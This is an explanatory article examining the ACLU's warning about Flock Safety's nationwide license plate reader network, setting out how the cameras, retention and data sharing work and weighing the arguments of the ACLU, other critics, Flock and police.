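# The ACLU's warning that Flock is building a nationwide AI surveillance network

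## License plate readers and the company Flock Safety

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that leases roadside license plate readers to American police departments, neighborhood associations and businesses. These cameras photograph every vehicle that passes, and software turns the plate into text that police can search. Officials and manufacturers often call them ALPRs (automated license plate readers) or LPRs. Flock keeps the records in its own cloud system, where a police department can let others search its records.

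The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that has gone to court and lobbied for constitutional rights since 1920, wants the cameras removed. In Democracy Now!'s *A Company That Trades Privacy for Profit* (July 2026), ACLU senior policy counsel Chad Marlow accused Flock of helping governments log "the comings and goings of every single person in the country". The ACLU's campaign page *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* describes the result as a "nationwide mass surveillance system" that police can search with few regulations and little oversight.

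Flock and many police departments respond that each town owns its data and that the cameras solve crimes. A third group would keep the cameras but regulate them much more strictly. Much of the dispute is about what a camera records, where the record goes and when it is deleted.

### One car, one camera

A Flock camera on a suburban road sits on a pole under a small solar panel and has a cellular card like a phone's, so the town doesn't need to run a power line or internet cable to it. When a car passes, motion and infrared sensing trigger the camera, according to Flock Safety. It takes roughly six to 12 still images of the car, according to a ZDNET explainer excerpted by the blog beSpacific, and sends them over the cellular network to Flock's cloud. The camera itself keeps no archive.

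Software then has to find and read the plate. Traditionally, such programs locate the plate in the picture, correct for angle and lighting, separate the characters, and identify each one by optical character recognition, the technique that turns a scanned page into editable text. They can also check the result against the formats states use for their plates and compare several photographs of the same car, since glare may spoil one image but not the next. Flock uses machine learning to read plates, which means its engineers trained the software on examples until it could usually tell an 8 from a B, instead of writing rules for telling them apart.

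The software uses the same images to record the car's make, model, color and body type, and distinguishing features such as dents, aftermarket wheels, a roof rack or bumper stickers. Flock calls this set of features the vehicle fingerprint or, in newer material including its paper on plate readers and the Constitution, the Vehicle Signature. The fingerprint is a large part of what Flock sells. In the data sheet for its Falcon camera, Flock promises usable evidence "even when a license plate isn't visible", because an officer who has only a witness's description can search for the car by its appearance.

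The system adds the time and the camera's location to complete the record of a passing vehicle, called a scan. Lieberman (2026), in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, an article on Flock's website, stresses that the company does not tie scans to names, birth dates or addresses, and that its plate readers have no facial recognition. This accurately describes the scan, but license plates exist so that the state can match vehicles to their registered owners. De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026), in *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance*, add that customers can choose software integrations that link plate numbers directly to other information in a police department's files.

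A hotlist is a list of plates that the police want to find. The most important one comes from the FBI, whose National Crime Information Center holds records of stolen cars, stolen plates, vehicles used in felonies, and wanted or missing people whose files may include a plate number. The FBI extracts the plates from these files and refreshes the list twice a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). Local agencies can choose which FBI categories to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a drop-down menu for this in Flock's administrative software, and one of the options is "Immigration Violator". Customers can also write their own hotlists, as Flock Safety (2023) told prospective buyers. A neighborhood association can keep a "safe list" of residents' plates, which marks their cars as belonging there; a resident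 can also ask to have the car removed from all footage, according to a fact sheet that Flock Safety supplied to the city of Westfield, Indiana.

If the plate matches a hotlist, the system sends officers an alert with the place and time of the scan. An alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the officer must first confirm that the information is accurate and up to date. A stolen car, for example, may still be on the list after its owner gets it back. Flock's public material also describes an alert as a lead for a person to check.

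Even if the plate matches nothing, the scan stays in the database for a length of time called the retention period. Flock's standard period was 30 days until August 2026, when the company cut it to seven (Capelouto, 2026, *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate*). But Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, quotes a privacy lawyer who objects that seven days is only a recommendation and that each customer's contract still sets the actual period. Officers can also export scans, and deleting a scan from Flock's system does not delete the exported copy. De Dora and Villegas Bravo argue that this effectively nullifies the limit for saved scans.

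Police can search the stored scans until they are deleted. An officer can enter a full plate, part of one, or a description in ordinary words, such as "red pick up truck". The search may cover one town's cameras or those of thousands of jurisdictions, depending on the sharing settings. The officer has to give a reason, and the system keeps an audit log of who searched and why. Flock has built more ambitious AI search tools on top of this system.

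The investigation of the December 2025 shooting at Brown University shows what searching stored scans adds to hotlist alerts. After a gunman killed two people on the Providence campus on December 13, the police had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates but no name or plate number. A hotlist could not have helped, because nobody knew which plate to put on it. As Gioino recounts, the police ran the description through a network of more than 70 Flock cameras with 30 days of history and found that the car had passed cameras 14 times since December 1. That gave them the plate, which led to a car rental, and they traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week. Nobody was looking for the car when the cameras made the scans from before the shooting. Under a seven-day retention period, the scans from the first days of December would have been deleted by the day of the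 attack.

### Why it is not a traffic camera

Flock cameras photograph passing cars whether or not the driver seems to have broken a rule. Many drivers who notice one mistake it for a speed camera, which, like a red-light camera, is used to ticket drivers who seem to have broken a traffic rule. Flock says that its plate readers do not monitor speed or issue citations. In the Westfield fact sheet, the company adds that customers commit not to use the data for traffic enforcement, unpaid fines, towing or repossession.

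Those limits come from contracts and policies, not from the technology. Cities and toll authorities elsewhere use plate readers for such purposes, and the Congressional Research Service lists automated tolls and traffic citations among the uses that the International Association of Chiefs of Police recognizes. A toll gantry also reads the plate of every car that goes under it, but it does so to send a bill. Critics of police plate readers are troubled by the store of past scans and the ease of searching it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026) identifies these features as subjects of particular scrutiny.

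### From break-ins in Atlanta to a national company

License plate readers existed long before Flock. British police scientists built the first ones in the 1970s, the US Border Patrol began using them in the late 1990s, and American police departments followed in the 2000s, at first mainly to catch car thieves. A 2020 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found that every police department serving more than a million people had plate readers, but only about 22 percent of all departments did. Cost was probably one reason. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new device, a large expense for a small town.

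Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer, was a victim in a string of break-ins in metropolitan Atlanta and asked why the local police had so little evidence. In 2017 he founded Flock with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd. They built their first prototype at Langley's kitchen table in three weeks, according to an account the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave when it backed them. Their first customers were homeowners associations, which Gioino reports still made up more than 40 percent of the business four years later. After that, police contracts came to dominate the business.

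Flock rents out its cameras rather than selling them. Marlow told Democracy Now! that the company offers local police departments the cameras, storage and data-sharing system as one package, so a department only has to sign. Marlow meant this as a criticism, but it is also a fair explanation of why the product spread, since a department with no technical staff can have a working system for an annual fee. According to NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras*, police in Washington, DC, signed a one-year, $336,000 contract for 67 cameras in December 2024, or about $5,000 per camera, and later extended it through the end of 2026 for another $201,000.

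The ACLU warned about Flock as early as March 2022. In *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, Stanley (2022) argued that the business model "effectively enlists its customers into a giant centralized government surveillance network". When a homeowners association pays for a camera to find out who stole a bicycle, the police gain another camera location. At the time, Flock advertised up to 1 billion plate reads a month.

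Investors liked Flock's model because each new camera makes the network more useful to existing customers, which is much the same reason Stanley disliked it. In February 2022 they invested $150 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Flock Safety's *Accelerating Innovation* (2025) announced another $275 million in March 2025 at a valuation of $7.5 billion, by which time annual recurring revenue exceeded $300 million. Investors added $500 million in April 2026. *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) puts the valuation that month at $8.4 billion, while Flock told Gioino's magazine, *Fortune*, that it was $8.3 billion. Annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, so in a little over a year revenue had grown by about two thirds and the valuation by about an eighth.

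Plate readers are also a shrinking part of what the company sells. Flock has moved into video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones and search software, and it told Gioino that more than half of its new revenue comes from products other than plate readers. Growth still fell short of the company's expectations, and on December 2 Flock cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

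Flock's competitors include Axon, Genetec, Rekor and Motorola Solutions, all of which the ACLU counts as leading sellers of plate readers. Another competitor, Verkada, received a letter of inquiry, as did Axon and Motorola, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

### How large the network is

An ACLU estimate published by Common Dreams in July 2026 put the number of Flock cameras at 80,000 to 100,000. In August, Flock gave a higher figure of more than 120,000 for Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

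A third kind of count comes from volunteers. Contributors to the DeFlock project mark plate readers on a public map, which showed about 130,000 in August, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). That number covers every manufacturer, though people sometimes quote it as if it were Flock's alone. By the end of August the map showed more than 137,000 readers, and the Congressional Research Service attributes over 80 percent of them to Flock. That is 110,000 or more Flock cameras that volunteers have seen and marked. They will have missed some, and may have left others on the map after a town took them down, but the company's claim of 120,000 looks about right and the ACLU's estimate looks low.

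The reported number of customers also varies, mainly because writers count different things. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives separate figures from Flock, which estimates that about 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 6,000 communities use its products. Those customers are in 49 states.

Flock told *The Washington Post* that its cameras record 20 billion scans a month, according to a story The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted in August. Divided among 120,000 cameras, that is about 5,500 scans per camera each day. If every customer kept scans for 30 days, Flock's servers would hold around 20 billion at any time, or a little under 5 billion if every customer kept them for seven days.

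## The ACLU's case against Flock

Democracy Now! interviewed Chad Marlow, who leads the ACLU's "Get the Flock Out" campaign, on July 21, 2026. The broadcaster's written summary credits him with more than he said. The summary calls Flock's database "AI-sorted" and attributes to Marlow the statement that the data "can be sold to third parties". In the transcript, he never mentions AI and makes a different point about selling data. The host, Amy Goodman, described the AI in an introduction that follows the ACLU's campaign page almost word for word, so the ACLU does make that part of the warning in writing.

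Marlow talked mostly about innocent drivers. He said that Flock's cameras photograph every car, that the pictures stay in a database "for a month or more", and that police across the country can search them, "as if you and I and everyone else were potential criminals". He blamed Flock's growth on its investors. He counted nearly 60 municipalities that had canceled a Flock contract or decided not to renew one in the previous 13 months.

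Earlier that month, Marlow and his colleague Jay Stanley had published *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (2026), which lists company statements that turned out to be false, including one that led Oshkosh, Wisconsin, to revoke a contract a day after approving it. In Colorado, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the press that the company had no federal contracts. Flock later admitted to pilot projects that gave Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Homeland Security direct access to plate data. Langley said that the company had "communicated poorly". Marlow and Stanley call such statements lies, which implies that Flock knew they were false, while Flock says it made mistakes. Either explanation is a problem for towns, which often have to rely on the company to tell them what the system can do.

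### Why the ACLU calls it mass surveillance

The ACLU's first objection is that Flock records people whom nobody suspects of anything. Flock doesn't dispute that its cameras photograph every passing car. In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, his September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Marlow (2026) said Flock makes about 57 scans a month for every person in America. But a commuter who passes six cameras each way on 20 working days accounts for 240 scans, and someone without a car may account for none. Marlow's claim that Flock records "every single person in the country" is therefore too broad, though the cameras do record a very large number of drivers.

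Whether police should have such records at all is a moral question, and Marlow's answer is that treating every driver as a potential criminal is un-American. That objection doesn't depend on how many crimes the cameras solve, and it doesn't apply to every roadside camera. The ACLU of Massachusetts, in *We’re privacy hawks. Here’s why we’re alarmed by license plate readers* (2026), accepts properly regulated speed cameras as a much smaller threat because they are designed to record only cars that commit a violation.

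Recording everyone would matter less if police deleted the scans immediately. Checking a plate against a hotlist takes seconds, and New Hampshire law gives police three minutes to delete plate data that has no connection to a crime. The ACLU recommends that law as a model in a guide for local campaigners, which the ACLU of South Dakota republished as *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026). Most of Flock's customers keep their scans for days or weeks and let other agencies search them. Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, cites Flock's figure that 75 percent of its roughly 5,000 police customers, or about 3,750 agencies, take part in National Lookup, the setting that lets participating agencies search one another's cameras across the country. The ACLU therefore overstates access when it writes on its campaign page that "any law enforcement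 agency with a Flock contract" can search the nationwide database.

Flock's software prompts officers for a reason to search, but not for a warrant. The ACLU argued in an April 2026 court brief that the government's use of plate readers violates the Fourth Amendment. The courts have not yet settled the question.

AI is central to Marlow's testimony. He told the senators that no number of human reviewers could search tens of billions of scans, but that AI has made it easy to find people's habits in them. He is only partly right, because police could already look up a known plate with an ordinary database query before the recent advances in AI. AI adds searches by description, and it can also pick out vehicles that no officer has asked about. In August 2025 Stanley described a Flock product that scans the movements of all the vehicles in the company's dataset and alerts police to those its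 algorithm flags as suspicious. He objects that police normally start with a suspicion and then look for evidence, whereas here the software produces the suspicion.

That product exists, but Marlow's most vivid examples are hypothetical. In one, a man with a drinking problem wants to attend an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting at his local church on Tuesdays at 8 p.m. He stays home because he fears that the police, with the help of AI, could work out from his car's movements why he goes there. That inference would require a camera near the church and several weeks of scans. A town that keeps scans for 30 days would have at least four Tuesdays' worth, but one that keeps them for seven days would have only one, and a single trip past a church reveals very little. Even with a month of scans, the police would be guessing, since a scan doesn't record who was driving or which building they entered.

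Worry about the guess can deter the man in the example from driving where he wants, even if the guess is wrong or nobody makes it. Marlow calls this the chilling effect and considers it the most serious harm. He supports it with comparisons to East Germany, China and North Korea, which are much more repressive than an American town with plate readers. Stanley offers some evidence from the United States. An abortion rights group told the news site 404 Media that calls to its hotline revealed "an overwhelming fear" among women of being tracked. Those callers aren't typical drivers, since they have more reason than most to care who can look up their trips. Neither Marlow nor Stanley measures how many people have changed where they drive.

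Marlow attributes the network's growth to pressure from investors. He told Democracy Now! that venture capitalists had put almost a billion dollars into Flock and "forced Flock's hand", because more cameras and more sharing bring more profit. The incentive is real, and Flock's investors have praised the same network effect. But Marlow infers the pressure from the incentive and quotes no investor who demanded more surveillance. Venture capital also can't be the whole explanation, because Axon and Motorola Solutions, which are publicly traded, are pursuing similar business models, according to the ACLU's own guide.

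Flock cut its standard retention period to seven days in August, but this is only weak evidence against Marlow. Flock said that about 90 percent of searches already happened within a week of the scan, so its customers lose little, and the change is a weak test of whether Flock would put privacy ahead of revenue. In *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), the ACLU wrote that the cut "may be a step in the right direction", but recommended 48 hours. It also worried about a new feature called Evidence Mode, which preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number. If Evidence Mode preserves everything an officer searches, and not only the scans that turn out to be evidence, Flock could end up keeping more data than before.

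Finally, the ACLU argues that few rules restrain any of this. On July 22 the ACLU of Rhode Island (2026) told the town council of South Kingstown that police use the cameras with "strikingly no statutory safeguards in place", and the council voted unanimously that month to end its contract. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who is investigating the company, wrote in *Why I Am Investigating Flock* that Congress has made no rules for the data that these camera networks capture. Some states do have rules, including New Hampshire's three-minute limit and a Connecticut law, passed with the ACLU's help, that strictly limits access to plate data. The campaign page's phrase "few regulations" is still accurate for the country as a whole.

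### Whether Flock sells data

Flock says it doesn't sell data. Marlow replied on Democracy Now! that this "is like Ford Motor Company saying it doesn't sell steering wheels". Police departments that subscribe to Flock pay for scans, often including those from other towns, as part of the service, just as car buyers pay for the steering wheel. Stanley (2026) had made much the same point in January in *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics*, describing Flock as a company that "sells participation in a nationwide license plate reader network".

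Flock and Marlow can both be right, because they mean different things by selling. In the usual sense, a company sells data when it gives records to an outside buyer for money, as a data broker does. Flock's competitor Motorola Solutions does this through its Digital Recognition Network, a unit that pays for tow trucks and other fleet vehicles to carry plate readers and claims 500 million reads a month. Stanley found that the unit markets the data to auto lenders and insurers, among others. Marlow doesn't accuse Flock of this in his comparison. He is in effect saying that the data is valuable because it comes with the service.

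The contract terms that the ACLU cites don't support the stronger claim either. According to the ACLU's guide, Flock's default terms give the company a "worldwide" license to use its customers' plate data. A town might reasonably object to such a broad right, but a license to use data doesn't in itself permit Flock to sell copies. In April 2026 Stanley warned that Flock had changed its terms in ways that appear to reduce towns' control over their data. Flock has also planned to bring in data from commercial brokers so that police could, in the company's words, "jump from LPR to person". That plan would give brokers' data to Flock's customers, and it isn't evidence that Flock gives its scans to brokers.

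Democracy Now!'s summary therefore goes beyond the evidence Marlow gave. Hawley's investigation covers how the data is "collected, retained, searched, and sold", and it may turn up contracts or payments that settle the matter. A ban on selling plate data would stop Motorola's trade with lenders but would not affect National Lookup, because its police departments pay for a subscription and share scans with one another. To shrink that network, a legislature would have to limit sharing or retention.

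### How the ACLU came to support a ban

The ACLU has worried about stored scans for more than a decade, but it used to accept some uses of plate readers. Its 2013 report *You Are Being Tracked* warned that the cameras were becoming a tool for routine location tracking. In 2015, according to the ACLU of Minnesota's *Legislative Data Practices Commission Testimony* (2025), the affiliate supported statewide regulation and called the readers a "legitimate tool" for narrow purposes such as finding stolen cars.

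Flock made the older worry more urgent. When the ACLU published its white paper on the company in March 2022, Flock had cameras in 1,400 cities and said it wanted to be in "every single city in America". The ACLU's 2023 guide, *How to Pump the Brakes*, was still less absolute than the current campaign. "We don't find every use of ALPRs objectionable," it says, in a passage that the ACLU of Florida reproduces. The guide generally accepted their use for stolen-car checks, AMBER Alerts (public bulletins about abducted children) and toll collection. One of its conditions, quoted in Criminal Legal News's *The ACLU Calls for a Moratorium on Blanket Recording of ALPR Footage*, was that police should not place the cameras disproportionately in low-income areas.

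The ACLU's position hardened in 2026. In February it released a model law that would regulate the cameras, but by May it was supporting something close to a ban. The ACLU's *Letter to Congress in Support of Amendment* (2026) backed a proposal by Representatives Scott Perry and Chuy García to stop cities and states from using plate readers for anything except tolls. The proposal made no exception for finding stolen cars or abducted children, uses the ACLU had been willing to allow three years earlier. In a June guide for campaigners, the ACLU reused parts of the 2023 text but advised that cameras from Flock, Axon or Motorola "should be opposed outright". According to the campaign page, Marlow told the Senate subcommittee in September that the best protection for privacy is to ban plate readers altogether.

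As a fallback, Marlow and Stanley advised local governments that insist on plate readers to limit data retention, data sharing and the crimes for which police may use them. This advice came at the end of the July 2 article, which the ACLU of Maine also published. ACLU affiliates have taken different approaches. The ACLU of New Jersey's *Protect our Privacy* petition asks for "No ALPRs. No exceptions." The ACLU of New Mexico and Flock both supported a bill to regulate plate readers. When a Flock executive then described the two as partners, the national ACLU denied it. *Wisconsin Needs a Statewide ALPR Ban* (McCray Jones, 2026) argues for a ban by citing criminal cases against officers accused of using Flock to follow people for personal reasons.

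Growth explains some of the change, since Flock now records about 20 times as many scans a month as in 2022. But an objection to stored records doesn't justify banning a camera that checks each plate and deletes it within minutes. For that, the ACLU also has to argue that limits on plate readers won't hold. Stanley argues that vendors can change their policies in an instant, that officers can give a false reason for a search, and that data is very hard for a community to control once someone has collected it.

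That is a prediction about enforcement, and New Hampshire is the obvious place to test it. If police there obey the three-minute rule, they have almost no history of innocent drivers' movements to misuse, so a ban would add much less protection. A ban would still prevent stops based on a wrong hotlist entry. The ACLU has long complained that the FBI's database doesn't meet the accuracy requirements of the 1974 Privacy Act.

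### Other vendors and other critics

Some towns have dropped Flock and bought plate readers from a competitor. Stanley warned in August that switching vendors alone may leave residents no better off, and can make things worse in some respects. Flock says it caps retention at a year, whereas the other leading vendors let customers keep scans as long as they like. New York City's police department, a Motorola customer, keeps them for five years. Motorola also has a contract through Thomson Reuters that lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, search its database directly. Axon compares better on sharing, since it has no nationwide pool and seems to require an agreement between individual departments. It also lets customers store scans on their own computers.

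Denver replaced Flock with Axon in 2026, and its new contract cut data retention from 30 days to 21, restricted sharing and barred federal access. Stanley thinks the city could probably have got the same terms from any vendor. If he is right, Denver's residents gained from the negotiation and little from the change of company. McCray Jones (2026), in *If You Love Flock Wait Till You Hear About Axon*, compares "Flock" to "Kleenex", a brand name that people use for a whole kind of product. He had in mind the Wisconsin cities of Kenosha, which has already moved to Axon, and Sun Prairie, which is considering it.

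This warning weakens one part of the ACLU's case. Much of the July 2 article is about Flock's false statements, which are a good reason to avoid Flock but not to avoid plate readers from a more honest company. To oppose those, the ACLU has to rely on its argument about recording and storing everyone's movements, which applies to any vendor whose customers keep the scans.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is the ACLU's closest ally, and in November 2025 the two groups jointly sued San Jose, California, over warrantless searches of plate data. *EFF's Policy Position on ALPR Surveillance* (Hamid, Schwartz and Tsukayama, 2026) calls plate readers "irredeemably harmful" and says mass surveillance with them "should not exist". Until that surveillance ends, EFF wants courts and legislatures to require warrants and set deletion deadlines. Its definition of mass surveillance covers the "collection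 and retention" of every driver's location, which may not include a camera that deletes each plate after checking it. But EFF probably opposes that camera too, since it considers the technology itself beyond repair.

The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, shares much of the ACLU's criticism but asks for less. It has federal lawsuits over warrantless use of plate readers in San Jose and in Norfolk, Virginia. When Flock announced its August changes, a lawyer for the Institute for Justice (2026) dismissed them as "half measures" that would not protect innocent people from warrantless surveillance. Yet at the September hearing its legislative counsel, Alasdair Whitney, told senators, "We're not asking for you to turn the cameras off", according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). He called a warrant requirement "the bare minimum".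 The firm's model bill would in most cases require officials to get a warrant to look up where a car had been, and would limit data sharing and retention. The cameras would still photograph every passing driver, and police could still use them to find a stolen car or a missing child.

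## The case made by Flock and the police

Flock begins its defense with the crimes that police don't solve. On Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe cofounder John Collison, Langley gave a fuller account of the thefts that led him to start the company. Someone took a gun from an unlocked car in his Atlanta neighborhood, and a police major told residents that he could do little without a license plate. Langley and a friend built a camera that photographed every car entering the neighborhood. About two months later, a thief took another gun, and Langley could identify the only nonresident's car there that night. Officers found the car within a couple of hours, with the gun inside.

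Langley says that in most big cities, crimes that injure nobody get the lowest priority. No detective will dust a car door for fingerprints, but looking up a plate takes almost no time. In its promotional material, Flock Safety calls plate readers a "force multiplier", meaning that a department with too few officers can watch roads it could never patrol. Langley (2026) wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Flock assists in solving more than a million crimes a year, a figure that depends on what the company counts as assisting.

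The search for the Brown University gunman is the best-known example, though Langley told Collison that Flock can't take full credit because a tip on Reddit came first. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes a second case, in which police used the cameras to track and arrest a former North Carolina police officer who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. If they were right, the cameras helped stop an attack before it began. But a grand jury declined to bring charges in June, so no court has established how dangerous he was.

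Another of Langley's examples is harder to check because he names neither the suspect nor the police department. He says a killer drove from Los Angeles to the San Francisco area and left his phone at home so that phone records couldn't place him at the scene. The case went cold until police found a scan of the car pulling into Los Angeles International Airport, where he had picked up his phone. The scan led them to the phone, and they could then build the case.

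Langley also argues that cameras can make policing fairer. Officers have traditionally gone to dangerous neighborhoods to look for suspicious people, he says, which perpetuates prejudice. An alert about a stolen car gives them a reason to stop that car whoever is driving it. "We don't care who's inside," he said, describing the attitude in Oakland, California. The argument holds for stolen cars, but people still decide where to put the cameras and which plates to add to a hotlist. Comparing camera locations and police stops across neighborhoods would show whether the bias has gone.

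### What a scan reveals

Flock's privacy argument starts from the fact that drivers already display their plates on public roads. Langley told Cheeky Pint that people on the government's roads, with the government's plates, constitutionally have "no expectation of privacy". An officer on a corner can read a plate without a warrant, and a camera reads the same plate. Lawyers disagree about whether this reasoning covers weeks of stored scans from thousands of cameras.

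Flock denies that the stored scans amount to following anyone. Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) says its plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people", and cites 30 courts in support. The company's *6 License Plate Reader Myths vs. Facts* (2023) says each scan is a picture taken at one moment and can't show where the car went between two cameras.

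Langley has been less careful with the word "track". He told Collison that all his first camera did was "track every car that came into our neighborhood", and that after 30 days he could tell who lived there from how often each car passed. A single picture could not have shown him that. Anyone with access to the scans could measure how much a whole network of cameras reveals about a driver.

Flock also says that its plate readers record vehicles, not people. Langley told Proton, a privacy software company that interviewed him for a documentary, that police "cannot search for people" with them. He added that Flock's video cameras, which can pan, tilt and zoom, are "focused on people" because cities put them in places such as parks. In one success he described to Collison, a 911 caller remembered only that the suspect in an attempted homicide wore white Converse sneakers. An operator searched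 footage from a privately owned camera for people wearing them, and officers arrested someone 17 minutes after the call. Flock's assurance therefore doesn't cover its video cameras. ACLU of Iowa's *Automated License Plate Readers* disputes it even for plate readers, warning that AI searches of their images could cover a car's occupants and bystanders.

After the Los Angeles Police Department let its Flock contract expire, Langley told the television station ABC7 that a plate reader takes "a static picture of a car". 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* disputes this, saying that Flock has repeatedly announced that its plate readers can record video. The company's product announcements should show which account is correct.

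Flock's best answer to the ACLU's complaint about recording innocent drivers is that nobody looks at most of the images. In its "Myths & Facts" sheet, Flock Safety writes that nobody ever opens images that match no search or alert, and that the system deletes them automatically. If so, a typical commuter has hundreds of scans in the database that no officer has seen. That would limit the harm from prying, but not the chilling effect that worries Marlow.

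Langley thinks that people judge the cameras more harshly than their phones because they can see the cameras. Phone apps collect people's locations, and data brokers use them to sell advertising. "But because we can't see it, we let it go," he told Collison. He considers his own online activity far more revealing than his trips to work and to children's birthday parties. He is right that people's worries are inconsistent, but a phone's owner can switch off location sharing, while a driver can't legally remove a license plate. Langley also undercut his own point by saying that anyone who knows where a person sleeps and works can identify that person. A few well-placed plate readers could supply both locations.

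### Who owns the scans

Flock says that customers own the data from their cameras, which means a police department decides how long to keep its scans and who else may search them. Flock's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* says that "nothing is shared automatically", and the "Myths & Facts" sheet adds that an agency can withdraw another's access at any time. In his August post, Langley wrote that this had always been the arrangement, but admitted that "some of our contractual language has confused the public". He promised a plain-English explanation of the contract.

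If the police own the scans, somebody local is responsible for them. Residents can complain to the council they elect, and the council can shorten the retention period or end the contract. But ownership gives little control if outsiders can search the scans without the owner's knowledge. Proton's interviewer raised that objection with Langley, citing Mountain View, California, where the city said that Flock had enabled nationwide searches without its permission. Langley disagreed, saying that customers control which boxes they check, but he conceded that Flock had made it "too easy" to switch on National Lookup by mistake. Flock has since removed the option in California, Washington and Virginia, whose laws keep plate data in the state. The contracts and the records of outside searches can show how much control ownership gives a town.

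Flock's other safeguard is the audit log, which ties every search to a named user. Langley told Proton that older plate readers had no such accountability and no limit on how long police kept the data. He welcomes news coverage of officers who misuse Flock because he wants other officers to know they will get caught. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, said it learned of misuse through Flock's audit function and then fired six employees, Rankin and Lauer report.

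A log deters officers only if somebody reads it. Langley told Collison that Flock keeps the audit record forever and that it is "publicly available". But according to his August post, more than 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 agencies that use Flock had published a transparency portal, the public web page on which an agency reports its searches. Readers would still need to check whether the other agencies release their logs in some other way and how often supervisors read the logs.

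### What police would lose without sharing

The United States leaves most policing to local governments, which Langley considers both good and bad. He says residents have a decent chance of knowing the officer who patrols their area, but "criminals don't really care where cities start and stop". Before departments could share data through a system like Flock's, he says, they coordinated by telephone and fax.

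On a podcast from Flock's investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he described a robbery at the University of California, Berkeley, during freshman orientation. Five people with semiautomatic pistols took an 18-year-old student's Jeep. Berkeley police entered the Jeep into Flock, so departments around the Bay Area could look out for it. Without sharing, Berkeley's officers would have received alerts only from their own cameras, and a stolen car can leave Berkeley in minutes.

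Sharing a hotlist also saves time. Langley told Cheeky Pint that a car stolen in South San Francisco goes onto a Bay Area hotlist immediately but takes 24 hours to reach the FBI's. The delay may be shorter, since the FBI refreshes its list twice a day, but even half a day is enough time for a thief to drive out of the region.

Langley's main example in favor of sharing across state lines is a human trafficking investigation that ended in 76 arrests in four states. Police from six cities, three state agencies and the US Marshals used Flock to work on it together. A town that shared data only with its neighbors would have been less useful to them.

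These cases support sharing within a region more strongly than they support letting thousands of agencies search one another's cameras every day. The agencies in the trafficking case knew or found out who their partners were, and could perhaps have asked for access for that investigation alone. National Lookup is easier to justify when police don't know where a car has gone and so can't know which agencies to ask. Audit logs and case files could show how many arrests depended on a camera in another state that police wouldn't have thought to check.

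### Who decides what the cameras enforce

Flock thinks that elected governments should decide which laws its cameras help to enforce. When the Denver television station 9News asked Langley about controlling how police use the data, he answered, "I don't think its my job to", in Notebookcheck's transcription. There is a serious argument behind his answer. Voters can remove a mayor or a sheriff but not the chief executive of a company in Atlanta, and a company that chose which laws to help enforce would be overruling the officials those voters elected.

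Flock Safety writes that in states without a plate reader law, each community decides for itself, and "that's not centralization; it's autonomy". Another of its posts presents the differences between towns as a strength of American federalism. A town can limit the use of its cameras to stolen car and murder cases, or allow their use for immigration enforcement.

Langley says he would welcome more laws. He told Collison that California's limits on how local police work with federal authorities on certain topics are "actually very simple" for Flock because they are written down. He finds it much messier where people merely disagree. Semafor's *Politicians criticize Flock cameras ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the company has called for tighter state guidelines. When Proton asked whether the public should have to approve a major new surveillance feature before police switch it on, Langley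 said "100%", but then said each city should decide how much review a feature needs, which would let some cities skip a public vote.

Some police leaders also want the decision kept local, but with a larger role for the police. Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that a community has a legitimate interest in both how police use information and how well they prevent crime. He thinks a balance is "more likely to come from department policy than company changes". Critics such as the Institute for Justice would object that this leaves police to write their own rules.

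Flock can't leave every decision to its customers, because it designs the software, and at least two of its own choices have changed what police could do. It now considers it its job to build California's ban on out-of-state sharing into the product, though Langley told Proton that it hadn't thought so two years earlier. Flock also paused its federal pilot projects after an outcry over federal access, according to Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025).

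Langley is reluctant to punish a whole department for abuse. He told Proton that misuse is "exceptionally rare" and that residents of a town with a few bad officers would still want a system that solves crimes. He has promised to fire customers who knowingly break the law, but he said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October that Flock had never dropped a customer over abuse (Constantin, 2026, *If a customer knowingly broke the law, we would fire them*).

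### How Langley has answered his critics

In 2025 Langley called the DeFlock mapping project a "terroristic organization". DeFlock publishes the locations of roadside cameras in plain view, so the accusation is hard to reconcile with Flock's argument that people can't expect privacy on public roads.

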